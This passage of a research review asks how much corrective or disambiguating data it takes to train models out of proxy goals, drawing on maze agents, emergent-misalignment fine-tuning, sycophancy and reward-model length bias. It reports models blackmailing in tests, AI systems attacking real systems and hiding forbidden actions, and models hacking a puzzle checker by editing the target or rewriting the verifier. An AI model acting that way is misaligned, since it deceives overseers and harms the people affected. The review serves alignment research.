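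This is good evidence that a high score on a targeted test can overstate what a model has learned. It is weaker evidence that indirect data are inherently better, because the two data sets also differed in quality. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%, nearly as high as with no further training. For the similar scenarios, too, adding ethical reasoning helped far more than showing good behaviour alone. The content of the replies mattered at least as much as how closely the situations resembled the test.

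The researchers also trained on documents that resembled the test even less, before training on any conversations. Some discussed the constitution, others were stories about AI systems that behave well, and none targeted the test scenarios. A large set of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% counts only blackmail and comes from a different starting point, so it is not comparable with the 22% in the table. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

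Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude. On this account, the stories worked by changing the model's predictions about AI characters in general, much as the copying task changed how networks represented sentences in general.

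The comparison with the grammar experiments is limited. Nobody has identified the surface rule that the blackmailing models followed, so it is uncertain whether the advice contradicted it. The researchers also used the blackmail test to choose among many versions of their training data, so the best version's score may be partly due to selection. The separate audit is therefore more convincing. A 1% rate measures how often one trained model misbehaves across scenarios, not how often repeating the training would produce a worse model.

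Targeted training sometimes generalizes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement extended to a benchmark the agents had not used, to multi-turn audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This may be because the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general abilities, so a method that helped on only one benchmark would have scored poorly.

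Models still misbehave outside the tests, however. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents are not a controlled comparison of training data, and they are compatible with the success of the advice data. Only some data sets have effects that carry over to situations far from the training data. Lindsey's team at Anthropic aims to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, but researchers still have to train a model on a data set and test it in such situations to find out whether the effects carry over.

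## How many does a reinforcement learning agent need?

When a reinforcement learning agent learns to play a game or navigate a maze, the two competing rules are an intended goal and a proxy goal. The training examples are levels, which are separate mazes or stages of a game. A level serves as a counterexample if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing the proxy goal. Researchers call such a level *distinguishing*.

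A distinguishing level gives the agent less information than a labelled counterexample gives a classifier. The label tells the classifier the right answer, but an agent that runs past a coin gets no reward and learns what it should have done only if it reaches the coin on another attempt. In games and mazes, ordinary training has needed roughly 1% to 10% of levels to be distinguishing, far above the 0.1% rate of counterexamples that was enough for RoBERTa-base on one task.

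### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

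They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a share of the training levels, and plotted the results on a scale from 0% to 20%. The plot shows two kinds of failure:

- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. The researchers measured this on levels with randomly placed coins.
- **Failure of capability:** the agent dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end. They measured this on levels like those in training, where the coin is usually at the end.

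Because the two rates come from different levels, they can't be added together to give an overall failure rate.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization but did not eliminate it, and higher shares reduced it further. The agents normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so 2% is about 2,000 levels.

An agent can also hit a coin by accident on its way to the end. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often. The coin probably influenced them somewhat, so "go right" may not fully describe what they had learned.

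Another way to vary the training levels is to change how far the reward moves. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the upper right corner. The agents still used the location as a guide unless the region was quite large. Even a two-by-two region puts the cheese outside the exact corner in about three-quarters of levels. But an agent that heads for the corner and looks around will still find cheese placed nearby, so these levels do little to discourage the proxy goal.

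In CoinRun, varying the coin's position within a limited range was enough. *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings, shows an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of the level and then collected coins wherever they were. Moving the coin slightly may matter more in this game because an agent that jumps over the coin on its way to the wall loses the whole reward.

### Dose-response curves in three mazes

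Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested much lower shares in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built three kinds of 13-by-13 maze in which a mouse moves one square at a time.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
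| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, which takes one key each | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate. For example, a level provides no evidence against the proxy goal if the cheese is walled off or lies on the mouse's way to the corner.

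Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. A program generated new levels throughout training, so an agent could not memorise the distinguishing ones the way a classifier memorises counterexamples. In ordinary training, the agent practised on levels drawn at random from this mixture. The researchers then tested it on 256 distinguishing levels.

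| Maze | Share of distinguishing levels needed in ordinary training | Training steps | Approximate number of distinguishing levels at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | 200 million | 156,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | 200 million | 16,000 |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | 400 million | 312,000 |

The numbers in the last column are based on an assumed 128 steps per new level, the length of each round of practice. They are far larger than RoBERTa-base's ten counterexamples, but these agents had no pretraining and had to learn to navigate a maze while learning what to look for. The percentages are closer to the 1% and 5% in two of Cruz and colleagues' reinforcement learning tasks.

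A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that an agent was lost, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that agents trained at low shares still did well on the usual levels and reached the corner or the dish on the distinguishing ones. In Keys and Chests, the researchers counted the keys each mouse carried, since more than three are useless when there are only three chests.

The 1% figure for Cheese on a Dish depends partly on how the maze was shown to the agent. The agent's input contained six copies of a map showing the dish and only one of a map showing the cheese, which made the dish more prominent. With one copy of each, agents pursued the cheese fairly reliably even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra copies of the dish map made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish. Only the input changed between these experiments, so they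 are causal evidence that a more prominent proxy raises the share of distinguishing levels needed. Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect when they enlarged a circle in an image.

### Why a small loss of reward can hide the wrong goal

An agent that pursues the proxy goal loses reward only on distinguishing levels, so if those are rare, its average reward is close to the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about the agent's return, which is its total reward in a level, with later rewards counting slightly less.

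Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of training levels are distinguishing. Consider an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere:

1. On the other levels, a share 1 − α, it gets the same return as the best possible agent.
2. On each distinguishing level, it loses at most 1, because the best return is at most 1 and its own is at least 0.
3. Its average loss over all training levels is therefore at most α × 1 = α.
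4. If training can stop at any agent whose average return is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one whenever α ≤ ε.

After training, the agent may meet distinguishing levels far more often. If they make up a share β of the new levels and the agent loses more than *C* on each, its average loss is more than β*C*. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and *C* = 0.9, an agent within 0.01 of the best return in training falls more than 0.9 short of the best return on the new levels.

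The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. An agent that pursues the intended goal also meets the standard in step 4, and the theorem doesn't account for anything that might make training favour one goal over the other, such as how easily the agent can detect the cheese. It also doesn't predict the 10% and 1% thresholds, because nobody knows the value of ε for a real training run.

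The same arithmetic gives the share of distinguishing levels, α, that would rule out an agent that always pursues the proxy goal. If the agent loses more than *C* on every distinguishing level, its average loss in training is more than α*C*. Training that always gets within ε of the best return therefore excludes this agent once α is at least ε/*C*, which is 2% when ε = 0.01 and *C* = 0.5. But an agent that fails on only a tenth of the distinguishing levels loses about a tenth as much, so training could still produce it at that share.

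Dividing by *C* means that ruling out a proxy goal takes a larger share of counterexamples when pursuing it loses little reward. This may partly explain the difficulty in Keys and Chests. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%, so a 50-step detour to fetch unnecessary keys cuts the value of the next chest by only about 5%, unless the mouse runs out of time. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cheese in the Corner needed about the same share even though a mouse that stays in the corner gets no reward.

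### Training for longer

Longer training should bring an agent closer to the best return, which means a smaller ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on Cheese on a Dish by extending ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three random seeds. The next table gives the approximate number of distinguishing levels, again assuming 128 steps per level.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Training steps | Distinguishing levels seen | Result |
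|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Intended goal |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,600 | Still misgeneralises |
| 0.1% | 1.5 billion | 11,700 | Gradually stops misgeneralising |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | Little improvement |

At 0.1%, more training largely solved the problem, but at lower shares it helped less and less. Agents may need some minimum share of distinguishing levels, however long they train. A simpler explanation, which fits the counts, is that they need to see several thousand distinguishing levels, whatever the share. After 1.5 billion steps at 0.01%, the agents had still seen fewer of these levels than the 0.1% agents had seen at 200 million steps, when those agents were also failing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train agents at 0.01% for about 15 billion steps.

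### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Ordinary training uses each distinguishing level briefly and then moves on to others, most of which don't distinguish between the goals. An alternative is to train more often on the levels where the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues select these levels by *regret*, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own return. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of about 0 when the cheese is there, and close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach.

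In minimax regret training, an adversary program searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, while the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal, because if the agent pursues any goal that loses reward on some levels, its regret will be high on those levels.

The researchers prove that an ideal version of this training avoids the problem at any share. In these mazes the agent can see the whole level, so some policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε, then its regret is at most ε on every mixture of levels, whatever the share α of distinguishing levels. If the adversary's choice falls short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound becomes ε + η. When an agent can't see everything that matters about its situation, even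 the best policy may have some regret, which weakens the guarantee.

The experiments used two practical versions. The first, PLR, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from the source data, estimates the agent's regret on them, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent on levels from the store. The second, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels by moving walls or the mouse's starting point. The cheese and the dish stay where they are, so a copy of a distinguishing level is normally a distinguishing level too.

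When 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, about one in four batches of 256 new levels contains one. The adversary can store that level and return to it for as long as the agent fails there, and ACCEL can turn it into many similar levels. In nearly all the experiments, the adversary chose distinguishing levels at a higher rate than they occurred in the source data.

The required share in the source data fell accordingly. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked at 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Ordinary training needed 10% in two of those mazes, which is 10,000 times as much.

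That result relied on a program that solved each maze to find the best possible return. Such a program is seldom available outside simple games. The other versions estimated the best possible return as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. PLR with this estimate was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

Regret-based training also takes about twice as long to run, because the agent has to try out new levels before the adversary can rank them. Extra computation is not the main reason for its success, at least in Cheese on a Dish, where most regret-based agents trained at shares below 0.1% did better after 200 million steps than ordinary agents did after 1.5 billion. At 0.01%, the regret-based methods would have drawn only about 150 to 300 different distinguishing levels from the source data, compared with 1,200 for the longest ordinary training.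 Repeated practice on those levels, and on altered copies of them, seems to have made up for drawing fewer.

Choosing levels only because the agent scored badly did not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the adversary to select levels with the lowest return in Cheese in the Corner, usually around 80% of its stored levels were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents performed poorly even on the usual levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because the best possible return is zero, so an adversary that measures regret correctly avoids it.

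### Where selection by regret fails

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When the maze has only three chests, the mouse seldom opens many by chance, so the highest return it has achieved can be well below the best possible one. For example, if the mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and it now opens one each time, its estimated regret is 0 while its true regret is close to 2. The adversary therefore passes over the levels the agent needs. These errors hurt ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to alter levels and so could move further in the wrong direction.

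The adversary also needs distinguishing levels to select. When the source data had none, neither PLR nor the standard version of ACCEL could produce any, and the agents pursued the proxy goal. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, was able to create distinguishing levels and succeeded even at a share of 0%. The designer may not need to know the proxy goal, but still has to make the relevant feature variable, for example by building a level generator in which the cheese can move.

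The agents also did worse when the adversary could rarely copy distinguishing levels. In this version, each altered level was distinguishing only with probability α, whether or not the original was, so the adversary could keep a distinguishing level but rarely make more from it.

Even when distinguishing levels are available, they may not cover every situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese only in a limited region around the corner in the distinguishing training levels, then tested agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training gave poor results for every size of region, while regret-based training succeeded in some cases. They also tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents failed when the cheese was in particular squares, a problem that a good average score on distinguishing levels can hide.

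All of this assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. In a maze, a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. When people or other models assign the reward, they are most likely to misjudge unusual situations. Selection by regret could then make matters worse. An agent that pursues the intended goal gets a low return on a level with a faulty reward, so its regret appears high and the adversary selects that level repeatedly. If the faulty reward favours the proxy goal, an agent that pursues the proxy goal shows no regret, and the adversary has no incentive to select the level.

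## What doses have been measured in fine-tuning language models for good behaviour?

Most of the studies closest to alignment training add examples of bad behaviour to a well-behaved model's fine-tuning data and measure how many it takes to spoil the model, which is the opposite of what a developer wants to know. The wanted and unwanted rules disagree on these examples, as they do on counterexamples, but the labels follow the unwanted rule. Fewer studies measure how many good examples it takes to undo the damage.

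In one set of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to misbehave in general conversation when about 4,500 of its 6,000 training examples contained insecure code, while about 120 examples of secure code repaired a model trained only on insecure code. Much of this difference comes from how researchers ran the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that good behaviour is much easier to teach than bad.

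### Cheating on a number puzzle

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file holds the program that checks it. The model can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target or rewrite the checker to accept anything. Passing the check without solving the original puzzle is reward hacking.

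A stronger model, o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 worked solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it sometimes cheated, so 187 of these solutions (about 1.2%) were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this set, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded any solution that passed the check.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Model | Hacking after reinforcement learning |
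|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen2.5-3B | About 60% |
| None | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to hack |
| None | Six other models | Did not learn to hack |
| 1.2% hacks | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% |
| 1.2% hacks | Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Below 20% |
| 1.2% hacks | Llama-3.1-8B | Near zero |
| Same set with the hacks removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Near zero |

The last row shows that the 187 hacks caused the change in Qwen2.5-7B, since fine-tuning on the honest solutions alone did not. The trained model also hacked on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where hacks rose from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. There it hard-coded the expected answers instead of rewriting the checker, so it had learned more than one way to hack.

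Hacking was still near zero when reinforcement learning began, so the 1.2% did not switch the model on its own. Reinforcement learning then rewarded hacks as much as real solutions, and the fine-tuning probably mattered because it made hacks common enough to be rewarded. If each training step covers 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, a model that hacks once in 100 attempts will hack two or three times per step, while one that hacks once in a million attempts would probably never hack during the run. When the researchers instead reduced the reward for hacks by a quarter to three-quarters, hacking fell below 20%.

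Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at 19% with the 5% set, and at about 45% to 52% with the other two. They conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, in contrast to research on data poisoning, which found that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant regardless of dataset size. But the sets were all the same size, so the number of hacks rose with the proportion.

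Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on 187 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. The smaller set had a larger effect despite containing fewer hacks, which made up about four times as large a share of its solutions. It also gave the model less practice at solving puzzles honestly, which may be part of the reason. Honest examples may even outweigh the hacks, since Qwen2.5-3B hacked less after fine-tuning with 5% hacks than without fine-tuning.

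### How much bad advice spoils a model?

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give bad car advice may advise someone who needs money to rob a bank.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. They claim that performance and good behaviour recover reliably only when at least half of the examples are correct, but their plots don't show a sharp change at 50%. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct, then levelled off. Misalignment was noticeable only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and wrong code caused none at any dose.

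The paper describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data inconsistently, as insignificant in one place and as a tenfold rise in dangerous answers in another. The point plotted for 100% correct data is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself could explain part of the gap between that point and the others.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on similar mixtures, also with 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples gave wrong health advice or, in separate mixtures, when 75% contained insecure code. With only 5% bad examples, the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active.

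Different test questions can reveal misalignment at lower doses. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the model general questions, first normally and then with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
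|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

On normal questions, the model seems to tolerate 90% bad data, but in the code format almost the full effect appears at 20%. The ordinary conversations were about things other than coding, so they were not counterexamples to writing insecure code. A model could fit the whole training set by behaving badly only when a prompt looked like a coding task. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers to coding requests, so their good examples contradicted the bad ones.

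The thresholds also depend on training settings and scoring. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment while preserving 97.7% of performance on the trained task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate varies with the judge, the cut-off score and the questions. A gap between 25% in one study and 75% in another may therefore not reflect a difference in the models or data.

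### Correcting bad examples

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, varied the number of good answers directly. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. He also fine-tuned it on versions of this set with some of the bad answers either deleted or replaced with correct answers to the same questions. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers to 56 general questions over three training runs. It also gives the approximate number of times each model trained on a bad answer, calculated from the size of each set.

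| Bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Bad answers seen | Misaligned after correction | Bad answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 6,850 | 28.5% | 6,850 |
| 685 (10%) | 28.4% | 6,500 | 24.8% | 6,160 |
| 1,712 (25%) | 26.8% | 5,880 | 19.5% | 5,140 |
| 3,425 (50%) | 26.3% | 4,570 | 14.1% | 3,420 |

Epifano trained every model for the same number of steps, so deleting examples meant that the remaining ones were repeated more often. Counting repeats, deleting half of the bad answers reduced the number used in training by only a third, which may make deletion look less effective than it is. But this can't fully explain why correction worked better than deletion, because a model with a quarter of the answers corrected was trained on more bad answers than one with half deleted, yet was less misaligned. Rewording 685 bad answers without correcting them didn't help, so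 the correct content seems to matter.

The same 1,712 corrections had a much larger effect in a separate stage after the bad training. They reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, compared with 19.5% when Epifano mixed them into the original training. As in the inoculation experiments described earlier, examples appear to work better when the model is no longer training on the old data.

### Does the repair last on other tests?

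Several studies have repaired misaligned models in a separate stage:

| Original bad training | Repair data | Examples | Misaligned answers after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | Secure code | About 120 | 0.1% |
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | Correct health advice | About 120 | 0.5% |
| Bad medical advice (Epifano) | Corrected answers to the same questions | 1,712 | 2.4% |
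| Bad medical advice (Epifano) | Correct answers to other medical questions | 1,712 | 2.5% |
| Bad medical advice (Epifano) | Ordinary conversations | 1,712 | 14.9% |
| Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Ordinary conversations | 10,000 | Near 0%, or 0.41% with the code format |

The repairs mostly held on other tests but were incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' broader test, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Epifano's repaired model still scored 10.5 points below the original on a 100-point scale for the quality of its medical answers. He did not test whether prompts resembling the bad training data would bring the misalignment back.

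Answer length can make a repair look faster than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Misalignment fell sharply after 40 good examples, and further bad training did not restore it. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, bad training could make the repaired model misaligned again, and the researchers conclude that the rapid repair largely disappears. They still describe a trend back towards good behaviour soon after the switch in training data, so their results cast more doubt on the figure of 40 than on repair in general. Epifano matched the lengths of his ordinary conversations to those of his corrections, so length is unlikely to explain the gap between 14.9% and 2.4%.

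### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The results of corrective training vary widely:

- *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic examples reduced a small model's sycophancy score from 0.24 to 0.01. The 100 test questions came from the same task as the training examples.
- *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models go along with false mathematical statements. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a selection from about 13,000 examples, with 90% of the selection aimed at sycophancy. The rate fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%.
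- Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, trained reward models, which score answers according to how much people are likely to prefer them, on 500 pairs in which the worse answer was flattering. Disagreement with human choices rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

More examples did not mean a larger improvement. A model can reliably reject a false theorem only if it can tell that the theorem is false, so the intended rule in BrokenMath may be hard to follow however many examples the model is trained on. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and training on the new pairs widened that gap.

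### A reward model's preference for length

Reward models often prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. A counterexample to this surface rule is a pair in which the shorter answer is better. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open data sets, so roughly 40% of pairs were counterexamples. Reward models trained on these data still learn a strong preference for length.

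That rate is about 400 times the 0.1% that made RoBERTa-base switch rules on one grammar task. Human preferences are noisier than that task's labels, and the quality of an answer is much harder to extract than its length. Making the two kinds of pair equally common does not always help. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that after one data set was balanced, the link between length and reward was weaker and accuracy was still above chance, but it also considers whether length bias goes beyond imbalance in the data.

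Targeted pairs reduce the preference further. Bharadwaj and colleagues padded the worse answer in 1,000 pairs and trained reward models to prefer the other one. They then tested how often the models chose the longer version of an answer:

| Training | Longer version chosen |
|---|---|
| Original reward models | 60.1% |
| 1,000 length pairs | 44.9% |
| 500 length pairs, plus 1,000 pairs against jargon and vagueness | 45.2% |
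| Human judges | 33.7% |

Half as many length pairs had almost the same effect, although the pairs about vagueness may also have discouraged padding. The test had only 100 questions, and the uncertainty range in the second row runs from almost no improvement to twice the measured improvement. The models chose long answers less often, but their disagreement with human choices fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance, so it is unclear whether they chose better.

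Wang, Donoway and Murfet's own experiment shows this trade-off more clearly. They reweighted existing preference pairs in training instead of writing new ones. The reward model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the better answer was shorter or plainer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it was longer or more elaborately formatted. When the styles matched, accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content, much as Jha and colleagues' networks dropped a surface rule before learning the intended one.

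Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, prefer short wrong answers to longer correct ones. If the padded answer is rejected in every training pair, a model can learn that longer answers are worse. Preventing this requires pairs in which the longer answer is rightly preferred.

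### Comparing the two directions

The figures of 4,500 bad examples and 120 good ones come from different kinds of experiment. In the first, the 4,500 insecure examples were mixed with 1,500 secure ones that opposed them. In the second, the model trained on the 120 secure examples in a separate stage, with nothing opposing them. This difference matters because Epifano's corrections worked far better in a separate stage than in a mixture. The model that needed repair had trained on 6,000 insecure examples, but that was the size of the data set, not the smallest number that would have spoiled it.

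Some of the difference probably reflects what the models had already learned. About 120 correct answers about health can't teach a model everything that is wrong with insecure code, deception and crime, so they more likely return it to behaviour it learned from much more extensive earlier training. In Epifano's experiment, ordinary conversations also halved the misalignment without correcting any medical advice. The small repair doses therefore measure how easily a model returns to good behaviour, and a model that had never learned that behaviour might need far more. In the pronoun experiment described earlier, where the model was still in pretraining, extra evidence did not restore a lost rule.

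Khalifa and colleagues' results also point to differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning data and the same kind of reinforcement learning, but only Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack. Comparisons with the smaller models are less clear, because the researchers updated all the weights in those models but trained only small added components in the larger ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of earlier safety training more directly by comparing ordinary models with versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made both versions of GPT-4o about equally misaligned. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice in o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning,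 where the model learns from answers it produces itself.

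## How much disambiguating data would alignment training need?

The measured rates suggest that training a model out of one known proxy objective would take between a few hundred and 100,000 counterexamples in a run of 1,000,000 episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task and the reward for it). No number is enough for a model that pursues whatever earns reward, because it also gives the rewarded answer on every counterexample.

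### The budget for one proxy

None of the curves above comes from full-scale alignment training of a current language model, so a developer has to use rates from smaller tasks. The last column of the table assumes that each counterexample takes ten minutes of careful human judgement, which is an invented figure.

| Borrowed rate | Where it comes from | Counterexamples in 1,000,000 episodes | Time to judge them |
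|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | RoBERTa-base on one grammar task | 1,000 | About 170 hours |
| 1% | Agents in the cheese-and-dish maze | 10,000 | About 1,700 hours |
| 10% | Agents in the other two mazes | 100,000 | About 17,000 hours, or eight working years |

These totals assume that a rate measured on a small training set also holds on a much larger one. If the number of counterexamples matters more than their proportion, a few hundred might be enough. RoBERTa-base needed ten on that grammar task, most of the less pretrained networks needed no more than about 100, and the idealised learner that lists exceptions needs slightly fewer as the training set grows. But the maze agents had trained on roughly 16,000 to 312,000 distinguishing levels by the end of the runs that worked. Using the number instead of the proportion therefore lowers the estimate only if alignment training is more like fine-tuning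 a pretrained model than training an agent from scratch.

The totals also depend on what the experimenters counted as success. The 0.1% figure comes from three fine-tuning runs, and a developer who can afford only one large run may want more disambiguating data than that figure suggests.

### Twenty proxies at once

A reward meant for good answers may also favour proxies such as length, flattery, confident wording and neat formatting. Suppose a developer knows of 20 proxies and writes separate counterexamples for each. If the counterexamples for each proxy equal 10% of a training set of 1,000,000 episodes, the developer must write 2,000,000 episodes, twice the size of the training set.

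However, one episode can contradict several proxies. If a short, plain answer that corrects the user gets a higher reward than a long, heavily formatted one that flatters them, the episode counts against length, formatting and flattery. The next table compares three arrangements. In the "independent" column, each of the 20 proxies conflicts with the intended goal in a random share *r* of episodes, independently of the others, so the share of episodes that contradict at least one proxy is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>20</sup>.

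| Share of episodes that contradict each proxy | Separate episodes for each proxy | Independent | All 20 proxies in the same episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 19,800 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 182,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 878,000 | 100,000 |

Contradicting all the proxies in the same episodes requires the least data, but it leaves out cases where the proxies disagree with each other. If length and flattery always agree in training, a model that judges by quality when they agree and by length when they differ will still fit every episode.

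Varying the proxies independently covers more of these cases. If each proxy is wrong in 10% of episodes, any two given proxies are both wrong in about 10,000 episodes, any three are all wrong in about 1,000, and any six are all wrong in only about one. No training set of this size could cover every combination, since 20 proxies can be right or wrong in 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 ways. The missing combinations matter because removing one misleading cue can increase the errors from another, as Alavi found with bird photographs.

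### Reasons to expect a smaller or larger budget

A capable model may need few counterexamples because it already represents the intended goal well. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiment, more pretraining lowered the switching rate, and about 120 good examples were enough to repair GPT-4o after it was trained on insecure code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that any capable model has strong reason to represent the user it talks to, the developer who shapes it and the grader that scores it. They expect these representations to sharpen as models improve.

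That argument applies to the grader as much as to the developer. The important factor in Lovering and colleagues' experiments was how extractable the intended feature was compared with the surface feature, and no study above measured description lengths for "what the developer intends" and "what the grader rewards". The second may well be easier to extract. A coding task often contains unit tests that show what earns reward, and every episode gives the model more information about the grader, whereas it may have to infer the developer's intention.

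Judges can also err, most of all where the goals diverge. Let *e* be the share of counterexamples on which the judge wrongly favours the proxy. If each wrong judgement cancels a right one, which is a simplification, the net rate of evidence for the intended goal is

*r*(1 − 2*e*).

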